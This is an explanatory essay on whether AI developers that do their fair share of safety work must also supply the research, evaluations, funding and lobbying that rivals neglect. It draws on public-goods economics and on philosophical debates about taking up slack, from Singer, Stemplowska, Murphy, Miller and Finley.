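# Whether safety-focused AI developers must supply the safety work their rivals neglect

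## What safety goods are and why they are undersupplied

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The group is small because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate.

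These companies also do much of the work that makes their models safer. They test for dangerous abilities, train models to refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse after release. Most of this work protects the developer's own product and customers, but some of it also helps other people, including rival developers. A safety good is safety work that others can also benefit from. Developers differ in how many safety goods they supply, which raises the moral question of whether the rest must make up the shortfall when some do less than their part.

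Four kinds of safety good matter most here. A developer can publish research, such as a method for detecting faults in its models. It can share evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and the software for running them. It can fund outside work through grants to researchers or contracts with an external evaluator, an organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. It can also lobby for a common rule, meaning one that binds every developer.

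### Who benefits and who can be shut out

In economics, a public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods by these two tests. An oil reserve fails both and is a private good. Ocean fish stocks are open to all but run down with use. A satellite network serves many users at once, but its owner can refuse access, which makes it a club good. A stable climate passes both tests, and so does a world in which AI systems do not cause disasters. The things that help prevent such disasters vary in whether they pass.

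Published safety research comes closest to a pure public good. A rival that adopts a safety method takes nothing away from the developer that found it, and the rival's users benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues class academic journals as club goods, but a paper that anyone can read for free is not one. Before publication, the developer can withhold its findings from anyone it likes. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, suggests that a laboratory might do so because releasing findings that also help to build stronger models could benefit competitors. A laboratory might also withhold a result until the public cares more about safety and would reward the announcement more.

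Evaluations and tools can be just as open, since one developer's use of a test does not stop another from running it. But as Blomquist and colleagues point out, people have to build and maintain them, unlike natural goods such as clean air. A developer may also have good reason to restrict access, because a test of whether a model helps with weapons development can contain sensitive material. If only the members of an industry body can use such a test, it is a club good.

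Money is different because a dollar given to one research group cannot go to another, and the donor picks the recipient. Blomquist and colleagues group research funding, computing power and specialised talent together as resources that are used up and that their owners can withhold. An external evaluator's time is similar, because staff who spend a week on one developer's model cannot spend that week on another's. The developer being evaluated benefits first, because it learns about its faults and can show customers that an outsider has checked its model. Others benefit if the evaluator publishes its methods or findings, or if it stays in operation and they can hire it later.

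A common rule protects everyone within its reach, including people who opposed it. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. Residents and rival developers can't be excluded from whatever safety such a law produces, though only its supporters paid for the lobbying. Rivals must also meet an obligation they may not have wanted.

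### Supplying safety goods and holding back models

A developer can also reduce risk by slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this choice formally. Two firms decide how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. The threshold represents things like the state of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). The further the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, the greater the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

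The question about safety goods is who does the work of raising the threshold, which that model takes as given. The duty to hold back is a separate subject, though the two are connected. In the model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, although a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. In practice, a developer can publish safety research while building models at full speed, or delay a model without giving anyone else something to use.

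### Why firms supply too little

Suppose a safety study costs $6 million and is worth $4 million to each of three developers. The study is worth $12 million to them in total, but a developer that funds it alone loses $2 million, so each would prefer that another paid. In Blomquist and colleagues' description of AI safety, each company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to free-ride, that is, to benefit from what others provide without contributing.

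This does not mean that companies neglect safety in general. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the accepted view in law and economics that customers reward safe products, provided they can tell which products are safe. Customers have less reason to do so when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a faulty self-driving car can injure its passengers, but also pedestrians, who did not choose the car.

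*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers, so competition pushes companies to work on that problem. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins customers less reliably, because they seldom see the difference. Research is also harder to fund because it has a large upfront cost and the knowledge spreads to others. A discovery costs a developer the same however many customers it has, but the developer gains less from it with each competitor that takes some of those customers.

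The evidence that AI safety is undersupplied is weaker than the theory. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. That inference is reasonable, but the survey measured opinions, not what developers spend. Trout also works for a company that insures AI products, and the article argues for compulsory insurance. Studies of pollution control, the closest older parallel, disagree about whether competition lowers investment. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and based its concern on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

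Economists have since built models of the race. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* presents one by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In their model, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a more fragmented industry moves more of a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

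A shared reputation could increase or reduce the supply of safety work. An accident at one developer might turn the public against all of them, which gives each a stake in the others' safety, but each can also rely on the reputation that the others maintain. Trout gives the example of nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American plant owners saw that one operator's failure could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and the industry's mutual insurer later made membership a condition of cover. Trout regards this as unusually effective self-regulation and gives part of the credit to federal regulators, who could revoke a licence when peer pressure failed. An industry can therefore overcome the problem, though this one did so after an accident and with a regulator's backing.

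AI developers could likewise split the cost of safety research. In the example above, three developers that paid $2 million each would all gain more than they paid. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes such joint work as a way out of a race to the bottom. Competition law is one obstacle. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that companies hold back from cooperating on safety because they do not know what antitrust enforcers would allow, and that Congress or the enforcement agencies should clarify the limits.

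None of this reduces supply to zero. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, and a large developer that fears a disaster, or values its reputation for caution, could be in the same position. Out of self-interest, however, it would supply only as much as its own gain justified, which will usually be less than would be best for everyone.

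### Tsoy's model of who gets paid for safety

A developer can be underpaid for its safety work even when it charges for that work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a supply chain in which one upstream developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the developer's does not.

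The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety data to collect for itself, *k*.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Accident costs fall as a firm's effective amount of data, *k* + *n*^ρ, rises, where *k* is the firm's own data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fit the firm's particular task less well than its own data do. But the provider's data help every firm at once, unlike the firm's own data, which help only that firm.

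While the firms still collect some data themselves, the amount of provider data that maximises the industry's total profit is

*n* = (*m*ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where *m* is the number of firms, λ is what a unit of data costs a firm and λₚ is what it costs the provider. The provider's own choice follows the same formula with one change: a factor smaller than one multiplies the contents of the bracket. If the firms pay by subscription, that factor is the provider's bargaining power, the share of the gain from each deal that it manages to keep. A provider that keeps half the gain, with ρ also at one half, would collect only a quarter of the data that would suit the industry best.

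The shortfall comes from the way the parties set fees. The provider spends money on safety work before it negotiates, and each firm then keeps part of the resulting saving. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. Together, the firms would be willing to pay the provider for more safety work, but each negotiates alone, so they don't. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider and recover some of the money by taxing the participants.

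In this range the chatbots end up no less safe, because each firm collects enough data to bring the total back to the same level. But several firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once, which is wasteful. If the provider does so much that the firms stop collecting data, its investment alone sets the level of safety. That investment may be too low or too high for the industry's profit, because competition makes each firm value safety more than the industry as a whole does. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

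Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and it treats the firms as identical. The main analysis has a single provider, though Tsoy argues in an appendix that several providers would charge lower fees and invest the same amounts. The most important limit here is that the provider can exclude people, because only paying customers get the safer model. A developer that publishes a safety method collects no fee from the rivals that adopt it. The shortfall should therefore be larger for published research than for the work in Tsoy's model, although the model does not establish this.

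### Three developers and 90 units of work

Suppose three developers of equal size, A, B and C, face 90 units of needed safety work. Each unit helps everyone equally, whoever supplies it. An agent's fair share is the part of a common task it would have to do if everyone did their part, which here is 30 units each.

| Developer | Fair share | Supplied | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
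| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 40 | 50 |

Slack is the part of the task left undone because some agents do less than their fair share, and here it is 50 units. Developer A is careful, meaning that it does at least its fair share of safety work. "Safety-focused" is a label that developers give themselves, so B could use it and still be 20 units short of its share. Which real companies resemble B or C depends on their records.

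The example ignores that real developers differ in wealth and in how much danger they create, that no common unit measures both a research paper and a month of lobbying, and that extra work by A might lead B to cut its 10 units. Setting these complications aside, the question is whether A must supply more than 30 units. The slack-taking view is that those who have done their fair share must do more when others do less than theirs, so A must supply more. The fair-share view is that duty stops at one's fair share, whatever others do, so A may supply more but does not have to.

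## The argument that those who comply must do more

The best-known argument for the slack-taking view is about famine. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. By November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer's argument runs as follows:

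1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things that do not matter much, such as fashionable clothes.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

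Singer illustrates the second premise with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a child's death. He also holds a stronger principle, that people must keep giving until giving more would sacrifice something as important as the harm it would prevent.

Neither principle refers to what other people are doing. Singer thinks it absurd that the passer-by would be less obliged to act if other adults stood around the pond and did nothing. He then considers a more careful version of the idea: if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough; nobody has a reason to give more than others in the same position; therefore nobody has to give more than £5. Singer replies that the conclusion omits the condition that everyone gives. The argument shows only that each person would owe no more than £5 if everyone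 else gave £5. Since not everyone will, giving more than £5 prevents more suffering than giving only £5.

Developer A's 30 units correspond to the £5 in Singer's example. If B and C had also supplied 30 units each, A would have nothing more to do. They supplied only 10 in total, so by Singer's reasoning A must ask how much harm it can still prevent and what it would have to give up to do so.

On this reasoning A's duty can also shrink. Singer considers the worry that a relief fund would receive more than it could use if everyone gave as much as possible. He answers that people who give later can see how much is still needed, and owe no more than that. It is harder for A to see what safety research is still needed, and if B has solved a problem and kept the result private, A may spend money solving it again.

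### The reason to save the next person

Singer's pond example has only one child, so it does not settle what someone owes after making one rescue. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are nearby. One adult walks away and the other saves a child. The philosopher Garrett Cullity argues that the rescuer's reason to save the second child is the same as in any other rescue: the child needs help and she can easily give it. The other adult's wrongdoing does not reduce the child's need.

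The rescuer might answer that she has already done her part. According to Brand-Ballard's review of Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity replies that having helped one person is no reason against helping another. He also considers the objection that the task belonged to a group that has since fallen apart, and answers that those who remain can form a new group with the same aim and divide the remaining work fairly. Each would then have a fair share of a different and larger job.

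The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) argues that although it is unfair if a willing donor must pay more because others refuse to, it is also unfair if people in desperate need go without help for that reason. The people in need lose far more, so anyone who cares about fairness should want the donor to pay. This doesn't show that the donor has a strict duty to pay, since an outcome can be fairer without anyone being obliged to bring it about, but it does make it harder to use fairness as a reason to give no more.

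### Stemplowska's version

Zofia Stemplowska, a political philosopher, defends a narrower view in her work on refugees. She argues against Liam Murphy and David Miller, the best-known defenders of the fair-share view. She starts from the claim that other people's wrongdoing already changes our duties not to harm. If you see someone put poison in a glass, you must not pass that glass to a thirsty person, though you could have passed it a moment earlier. She sees no reason why wrongdoing should affect our duties to help any less. On her view, our duties depend on what remains to be done, including what others have wrongly left undone.

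She then argues that the people who could help must both solve the problem and divide the work fairly if they can. If the only fair division would leave people without help, solving the problem comes first.

The most important step in Stemplowska's argument is her claim that only an unreasonable burden excuses someone from relieving dire need, and that unfairness alone does not make a burden unreasonable. Suppose saving a second child takes five minutes, whether the other adult is injured, absent or idle. If the rescuer would have to spend those five minutes when the other adult is injured or absent, it follows from Stemplowska's view that the rescuer must also do so when the other adult is idle, although she can then complain about the idle adult. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain how the idle adult's fault makes the same five minutes too much to ask.

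Stemplowska's argument covers only cases of dire need. A university faculty has a shared duty to mark exams, but she doubts that conscientious lecturers must mark the scripts their colleagues neglect. She also doubts that conscientious parents must do other parents' share of tidying a school after an event. She doesn't argue for these judgements, but they fit her theory. Nobody is in dire need when exam results come late, so the unfairness to the lecturers can be enough to excuse them from the extra marking.

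Stemplowska also disagrees with David Owen, another political philosopher, about where the duty comes from. Owen bases it partly on states forming a community that could set up a system to make everyone contribute. Stemplowska thinks the need is enough to create the duty, and that a community matters because its members can help more effectively together. On her view, developer A would have the duty even if it had never agreed to a joint project with B and C.

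### How much slack

A duty to take up slack need not require taking up all of it. In the three-developer case, A would take up all the slack by supplying 80 units, its own 30 plus the 50 that B and C left undone. Suppose that supplying more than 60 units would burden A more than morality can require. A then supplies 60 and B supplies 10, which leaves 20 of the 90 units undone. A has fulfilled its duty, and B and C are responsible for the remaining 20.

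Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that how much each rescuer owes depends on what the rescuer is able to do, how much need there is, how much burden a person can reasonably be required to bear, and how much of the need others can be expected to meet. Finley points out that "expected" has two meanings. If one rescuer, C, refuses to supply the 30 units it owes, we expect 30 units from C in the sense that it ought to supply them, but we predict that it will supply none. C's refusal leaves another rescuer, A, facing more need, but it doesn't reduce what C owes.

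Any limit on what A must do depends on how one counts costs. Cullity distinguishes iterative counting, which treats each person in need as if they were the first, from aggregative counting, which includes what the helper has already given. Suppose each unit of safety work costs A $1 million, and A could easily afford any single unit. On iterative counting, A considers only whether the next $1 million is too much, and so continues to 80 units. On aggregative counting, A can consider whether $80 million in total is too much. The limit of 60 units makes sense only if A may use aggregative counting.

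Cullity shows that iterative counting leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand, which requires people to keep giving to aid agencies until no lives remain to save, or until their share of the cost of saving one more life would alone be a large enough sacrifice to excuse them. He rejects this demand, arguing that we have reason to save a drowning man partly because of the friendships and projects he would go on to enjoy. But someone's interest in a thing gives us no reason to help him get it if it would be wrong for him to have it, just as we have no reason to repair a gangster's jammed gun. If the Extreme Demand were true, it would be wrong to leave much room in one's life for friendships and projects, so the drowning man's interest in them would give us no reason to save him. Since it plainly does give us a reason, the Extreme Demand undermines the judgement about rescue on which it rests.

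Brand-Ballard is not persuaded by Cullity's argument. Suppose a man drops a bag of diamonds in a river, and he stole all but a few of them. His interest in his own diamonds is still some reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. In the same way, a drowning man who gives too little to charity still has a claim to rescue. Letting him drown would not make anyone more generous, so nothing outweighs his claim. If Brand-Ballard is right, Cullity has not shown that the helper may stop. In any case, Cullity's chapter *Requirement* (2004) allows some personal spending but rules out much of what affluent people buy.

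Cullity's limit also applies awkwardly to companies. A developer has no friendships to protect, although its staff and owners do. Singer accepts that people who wear themselves out become less effective helpers, and this is a better basis for a corporate limit. A developer that went bankrupt paying for safety research could do no more of it. This reason is easy to abuse, because a company can describe almost any spending on growth as an investment in its future ability to do safety work. The justification is credible only if the company later does that work.

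Philosophers also disagree about whether unfairness counts toward the limit. Finley describes Joe Horton's argument that the objection to doing other people's work grows stronger with the amount of it, so that unfairness and burden together can end the duty sooner than burden alone. Anja Karnein holds that unfairness counts only against the people who failed to do their share, for example when deciding what compensation they owe. Finley leans toward Karnein. If Horton is right, A might reach its limit at 50 units, even if it could have been asked for 60 after a natural disaster. The five-minute rescue case supports Karnein when the extra work is small, but it is less decisive when A has to do the work of a whole second company.

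Finley also explains why A can complain about both of its rivals. With a limit of 60, B could argue that its failure did not add to A's burden, because C's absence would have left A supplying 60 even if B had supplied its full 30 units. Finley answers a similar excuse with an idea that Alvin Goldman developed to explain why citizens should vote. A vote for the winner helps cause the victory even if the winner would have won without it. Likewise, B's failure helps cause A's extra burden even though the burden would have been the same without it. On Finley's account, people who leave slack wrong both those who need help and those who take up the slack.

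### Whether others may force the extra work

Stemplowska goes further and argues that the duty is enforceable, meaning that others may in principle compel someone to fulfil it. Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, agrees that a state that has done its share may owe more as a matter of justice, but disagrees with her about who may enforce the duty.

In Owen's example, five states with equal capacity must provide 30 units of refugee protection, so each state's fair share is 6. The state that borders the refugees' country provides 12 units, three others provide 4 each and refuse to do more, and the fifth provides 6. Owen argues that the border state and the fifth state should split the remaining 18 units equally, at 9 each. Each additional unit tends to strain a country more than the last. For example, a health service that copes well with 6 units may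 struggle with 9. Moving 3 units from the border state to the fifth therefore makes the distribution less unequal, even though the fifth state now does more than its share. Safety work may differ, because a developer that has already built a testing team may need less effort for each further test.

Matthias Hoesch, to whom Owen is replying, thinks the fifth state has no duty of justice to take the extra 3 units. It must accept refugees who reach its border if it cannot safely send them to a state that has done less. But once it has done its share, it may use border policies to limit how many arrive, as long as this does not force another state to carry more than the fifth state does. The fifth state could resist if the border state tried to force it to take more. Hoesch also denies that international institutions may coerce it, because most of the states behind them do less than their own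 share. Owen accepts that this last objection is reasonable under present conditions, but still holds that the fifth state owes the help, whether or not anyone may enforce it.

Stemplowska rejects the right to resist. She agrees that a state which neglects its own share wrongs a complying state by forcing it to do more, and that the complying state can claim compensation for both the extra work and the coercion. But it owes the help to the refugees, and resisting would harm them. Similarly, she argues, you have a right that nobody steal your car, but you may not shoot a bystander in the leg to stop the thief. She also objects to letting a state limit arrivals. In her example, ten people are drowning in a lake, and each of ten rescuers is responsible for one zone. One rescuer has saved a person and knows that the other nine will save nobody. Stemplowska finds it unacceptable for this rescuer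 to fence off her zone so that no one else can reach it.

The same dispute could arise among developers. Suppose B and C control an industry body and vote to charge A for the missing 50 units. Hoesch's reasoning would let A refuse to pay. Stemplowska's would require A to pay if the money met a dire need and the cost was reasonable, though B and C would wrong A and owe it compensation. Her position is uncomfortable because it lets the companies that caused the shortfall decide who fills it. It is easier to accept when a government forces A to pay. Even then, Owen has argued that forcing a complier to do more wrongs it if the same pressure would have made the others do their part, and a government that can charge A can usually charge B and C as well.

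### From drowning people to safety research

All of these arguments draw on cases in which someone is clearly in danger and help clearly works. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland defend enforceable duties to help others at "relatively moderate cost" because such duties best fit our intuitions about imagined rescues. Valentini (2019), in *Arguing for assistance-based responsibilities*, questions whether intuitions are a sufficient basis for these duties. The question is more pressing for AI safety, which differs in several ways from rescuing someone from a pond.

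Only some safety work meets a dire need. Research that would prevent an AI system from helping to cause mass deaths could meet Stemplowska's condition. Work that makes a chatbot more accurate about restaurant opening hours does not, so A has no duty to do B's share of it. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a developer that publicly calls the danger grave cannot easily deny that the need is dire when asked to do more.

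The benefit of an extra unit of safety work is much less certain than that of pulling a child from a pond. Cullity defends the rescue analogy against the objection that one person's donation makes no perceptible difference to any identifiable person. His defence helps here, since the people whom safety research might save are also unidentified. But a relief agency has a record of delivering food, whereas a safety method may fail, or may work on today's models and not on later ones.

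Suppose a unit of research costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by one in a million. On average it saves ten lives, at $100,000 each. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the same money saves a hundredth of a life on average. Nobody has a measurement that shows which figure is closer to the truth.

Uncertainty about success does not remove the duty. A bystander should throw a rope to a drowning man even if it will probably fall short, because throwing it takes almost no effort. But the less likely success is, the less sacrifice morality can reasonably require. Because of the uncertainty, A would also do better to find out which units help, and to drop those that don't, before funding 50 more of a familiar kind.

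A low estimate also creates a problem for arguments that start from Singer. His principle is about preventing suffering in general, so if malaria nets would save far more lives for the same $1 million, it favours the nets. To show that A must take up slack in safety work in particular, the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that safety work is the best use of A's money or that A's skills make it unusually good at this work. A might also have a special responsibility because it builds the technology, but that is a different argument from the one about bystanders.

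Some of the slack is also work that A cannot do. Finley's list begins with what a rescuer is able to do, and A cannot test models that C keeps private. If 20 of the 50 missing units are tests of C's unreleased models, A can take over at most 30, however much it is willing to spend.

Finally, partial help may not bring a proportional benefit. A comment on *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* describes a patient who needs two doses of a medicine. One dose makes him sick without curing him, so a donor whose partner fails to contribute should give both doses or neither. Some safety work is similar. A set of tests that covers two-thirds of the ways a model could help someone build a weapon may protect few people if an attacker can use the remaining third. If the 90 units were of this kind, A could waste most of its extra effort by supplying 60 and leaving 20 undone. It would do better to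 choose a smaller project that it can finish.

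## The argument that duty stops at a fair share

Liam Murphy defends the fair-share view by appealing to fairness, not to how much people must sacrifice to help. He argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people who complain that morality is too demanding are doing little more than defending the status quo. He objects to utilitarianism, the theory that everyone should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, because it makes unfair demands on the people who follow it while many others do not.

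Murphy sees helping others as a project that people carry out together. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that, on this view, each person separately owes it to everyone else not to harm them, while the duty to rescue falls on the whole group of people in a position to help. Each member of the group owes a fair part of what it must do. Murphy's compliance condition adds that people who do their part should never have to do more than they would if everyone did theirs.

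This principle can still require a lot. In Singer's famine the fair share was only £5 because so many people could give. With only three developers, each owes a third of the 90 units of safety work. If the task grew to 900 units, A would owe 300 and could not use Murphy's argument to object.

The compliance condition seems least plausible in small emergencies. Keith Horton's *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) uses the case of the two drowning children, in which Jane is willing to help and John refuses. According to Horton, Murphy accepts that Jane does not have to save the second child. Kugelberg and Stemplowska instead read Murphy as allowing that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. Safety work comes back with every new model, so it resembles a repeated emergency, and A could stop at 30 units on either reading.

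### When the shares are fixed

If each person owes a share of a group's duty, we need to know when the shares are set. Suppose ten children are drowning and each of ten adults ought to save one, but five adults leave. Dividing the work again seems natural, and each remaining adult would then have to save two children. Murphy rejects this second division because it would create the extra work that the compliance condition rules out. So he has to keep the shares that were set when all ten adults were there.

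Kugelberg and Stemplowska see no principled way to choose the moment at which shares are fixed. One adult might reach the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later. Among developers, the choice affects how much each owes. Suppose a fourth company, D, enters the market, adds nothing to the 90 units of need and does no safety work. If shares are fixed before D arrives, A owes 30 units. If they are fixed afterwards, A owes 22.5, so the arrival of another shirker would reduce A's duty while the need stayed the same.

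Murphy could look for a moment before anyone did wrong. Stemplowska answers that much of the need in the world begins with wrongdoing. Many refugees, for example, need protection because their own states failed in their duties. Murphy could instead limit the duty to help to natural disasters, but then nobody would owe anything to children whose parents were murdered. Anyone who accepts a duty to those children accepts that one person's wrongdoing can add to another person's duties.

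Stemplowska's main argument against fixed shares is another lake case, and she credits its central idea to the philosopher Victor Tadros. Ten children are drowning, and each of ten adults ought to save one. One adult saves all ten without noticeable sacrifice. If other people's actions cannot change a person's share, each of the other nine adults still has a duty to save a child, although no children are left in the water.

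A defender of Murphy might say that the nine duties lapse because nobody can fulfil them any longer. Stemplowska replies that this concedes the main point, since what each adult owes then depends on what remains to be done after others have acted. The defender might add that the nine now owe the rescuer something for her trouble. But she had no trouble, and in any case the nine owed their original duty to the children.

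The lake case defeats the view that shares are fixed, but it is a weaker objection to the view that a fair share is a maximum. Murphy could accept that duties shrink when others do more and still deny that they can grow past the original share when others do less. The compliance condition, as he states it, only limits how much a complier must do. He would then need a reason why fairness among rescuers should limit what they owe the people in the water, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska doubt that he has one.

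### Miller's argument from responsibility

David Miller reaches a similar limit by a different route. His chapter *Taking up the slack?* (2013) deals with cases in which many agents could avert a harm together, a fair division tells each of them what to do, and some who could have done their part do not. One example is an agreement to protect ocean fish, with a quota for each country. His argument has four steps:

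1. The group as a whole has a duty to prevent the harm.
2. The group cannot make decisions as a single agent, so its duty takes effect through a fair division among its members.
3. A member who has done its part has fulfilled its duty of justice.
4. The injustice that remains is the responsibility of the members who shirked, and of nobody else.

Miller also appeals to the shirkers' status as responsible agents. A rescuer who walks away is responsible for the delay he causes, unlike a tree that falls across the path. Miller thinks that if the other rescuers simply take over his work, they treat him as though he were no more responsible than the tree.

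Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we do not usually refuse to help victims because someone else is responsible for their situation. A bystander who bandages a stabbing victim does not excuse the attacker. The fourth step therefore seems to confuse two kinds of responsibility. B and C can still be to blame for the missing work, but it doesn't follow that A owes nothing to the people it would have protected.

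Owen objects that a group with a shared duty is also responsible for making its members comply. He imagines a neighbourhood that provides lifeguards for a local swimming spot but chooses not to penalise those who leave early. One day thirty children are drowning and five lifeguards are present. Three of them save four children each and go home. Owen argues that the other two must save nine each, unless this would put their own lives at unreasonable risk. If they could stop at six, the children would suffer for the neighbourhood's decision not to enforce its rota. This argument applies to A only as far as A had some say over whether developers face penalties. A company that had worked to prevent such penalties would be in much the same position as the two remaining lifeguards.

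Miller thinks a state that has taken its fair share of refugees still has a humanitarian duty to help the rest, but others may not enforce it as they may enforce a duty of justice. A state that ignores this duty may be selfish, but on his account it is not unjust. Refugees left without protection have a complaint first against the states that shirked, and a secondary complaint against any complying state that could have helped them without an unreasonable burden.

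The distinction also affects who decides. Miller thinks a state must fulfil its duties of justice whatever its citizens prefer, but should consider their wishes about humanitarian help. If the same holds for companies, A's owners could not vote down the first 30 units, but they would have a say over anything more. A government could force B and C to supply their missing 50 units, but it could not force A to supply them instead.

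Miller allows one exception. When the members of a real team take on a task together and some drop out, the rest may have a duty of justice to finish it. Three companies that happen to sell similar products are not such a team. If A, B and C had jointly promised to build a particular set of safety tests, they might count as a team, and A could then owe the part that the others failed to build.

Miller's argument also assumes that everyone knows what the fair shares are. Frontier developers have not agreed on how to divide safety work, and a company that estimates its own share has an interest in a low figure. A can use the argument only if someone else can check that it has done its part.

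### What rescuers owe victims and each other

Anja Karnein accepts much of what Murphy and Miller say, including that taking up slack can be unfair to those who do it and that responsibility can stay with those who shirked. But she argues that in a number of circumstances there is still a duty to take up the slack, because what rescuers owe to people in need is a separate question from how the rescuers relate to one another.

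Applied to developers, this means that A cannot excuse itself to the people at risk by pointing to C's neglect, because those people are not party to the dispute between A and C. C also cannot dismiss A's complaint by pointing out that the work got done. The more familiar defence of slack-taking weighs the unfairness to A against the victims' interests and finds that the interests weigh more. On Karnein's account, the unfairness instead counts when A and C settle matters between themselves.

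An example from Kugelberg and Stemplowska supports this separation. Five people are in hospital because someone used a sick dog to infect them with rabies, and another five are there because they stumbled on an infected dog. Only the first five were wronged, which gives them a claim against the attacker, but all ten should have an equal chance of timely treatment.

Moreau argues in *Objectionable Obligations* that people often have a real duty and also a legitimate complaint about having it. When a railway company lays its tracks negligently, local rescue workers face far more accidents than workers elsewhere. They must still save the passengers, but they can complain that the duty keeps falling on them. The size of the burden alone would not justify that complaint, since rescue workers may have just as much to do after an earthquake without anyone having wronged them.

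Moreau thinks that such a complaint can affect whether a person may claim compensation, who may criticise them and how far the state may enforce the duty. She also says that people with unfair duties are under pressure to keep quiet. Many women who do most of the caring in a family feel guilty about objecting, as if a better person would overlook the unfairness. A developer known for caution could face the same pressure. Accepting the extra work without protest should not count as giving up its claims against other developers.

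### Six children and three rescuers

Finley agrees with Murphy that it is unfair to have to take up others' slack, but he blames the shirkers, not the moral principle that requires others to step in. He calls the shirkers' conduct burden dumping. When one adult saves both drowning children because the other does nothing, Finley thinks the idle adult has committed two wrongs, failing in a duty to one of the children and leaving his work to the other adult.

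The charge is harder to prove when several people shirk at once. Finley imagines that he, Smith and Jones find six children drowning. All three swim equally well, and each can easily save two children but no more than three, so a fair share is two each. Finley saves two, sees that Smith and Jones will do nothing, and saves a third. By then it is too late to save the other three.

Jones can excuse herself by pointing to Smith, just as developer B could by pointing to C. Smith was never going to help, so if Jones had helped, she and Finley would have saved three children each. Finley saved three anyway, so Jones can say that she added nothing to his burden. Smith can make the same argument about Jones. If both excuses work, Finley has done extra work and neither Jones nor Smith is to blame for it.

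| | Finley | Jones | Smith | Children saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone helps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Only Smith refuses | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Smith and Jones refuse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Jones is right about Finley's column, but the last column shows how Jones's refusal harmed the children. Her excuse also works only if she would have had to save a third child herself once Smith refused, so it relies on a duty to take up the slack.

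Finley still has to show that Jones wronged *him*. Part of his answer is Goldman's point about voting, which implies that Jones is one cause of his extra work even if she could not have reduced it. Jones can accept this and still object that it is unfair to blame her for work she could not have reduced.

Finley replies with a case about poison. Smith and Jones each hold one of the antidote's two ingredients, and neither ingredient works alone. If Smith refuses to give up his ingredient while Jones offers hers and pleads with him, Jones is not responsible for the death. If neither is willing, both are responsible, although neither could have saved the victim alone. Jones owed a willingness to do her part, which she could have shown whatever Smith did. Likewise, a rescuer at the pond shows that willingness by saving a fair share of the children.

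This answer depends on Jones having had a fair opportunity to act well. Finley borrows that condition from David Brink and Dana Nelkin, who hold that people deserve blame only if they could recognise what they ought to do, could act on that knowledge, and were not under coercion or similar pressure. Jones can see the children, but Developer C can't see an AI catastrophe in the same way and might reasonably believe that the danger is small. If so, A may have no grounds to blame C. But A would still owe the extra work if the danger were real, because the people at risk would need it just as much.

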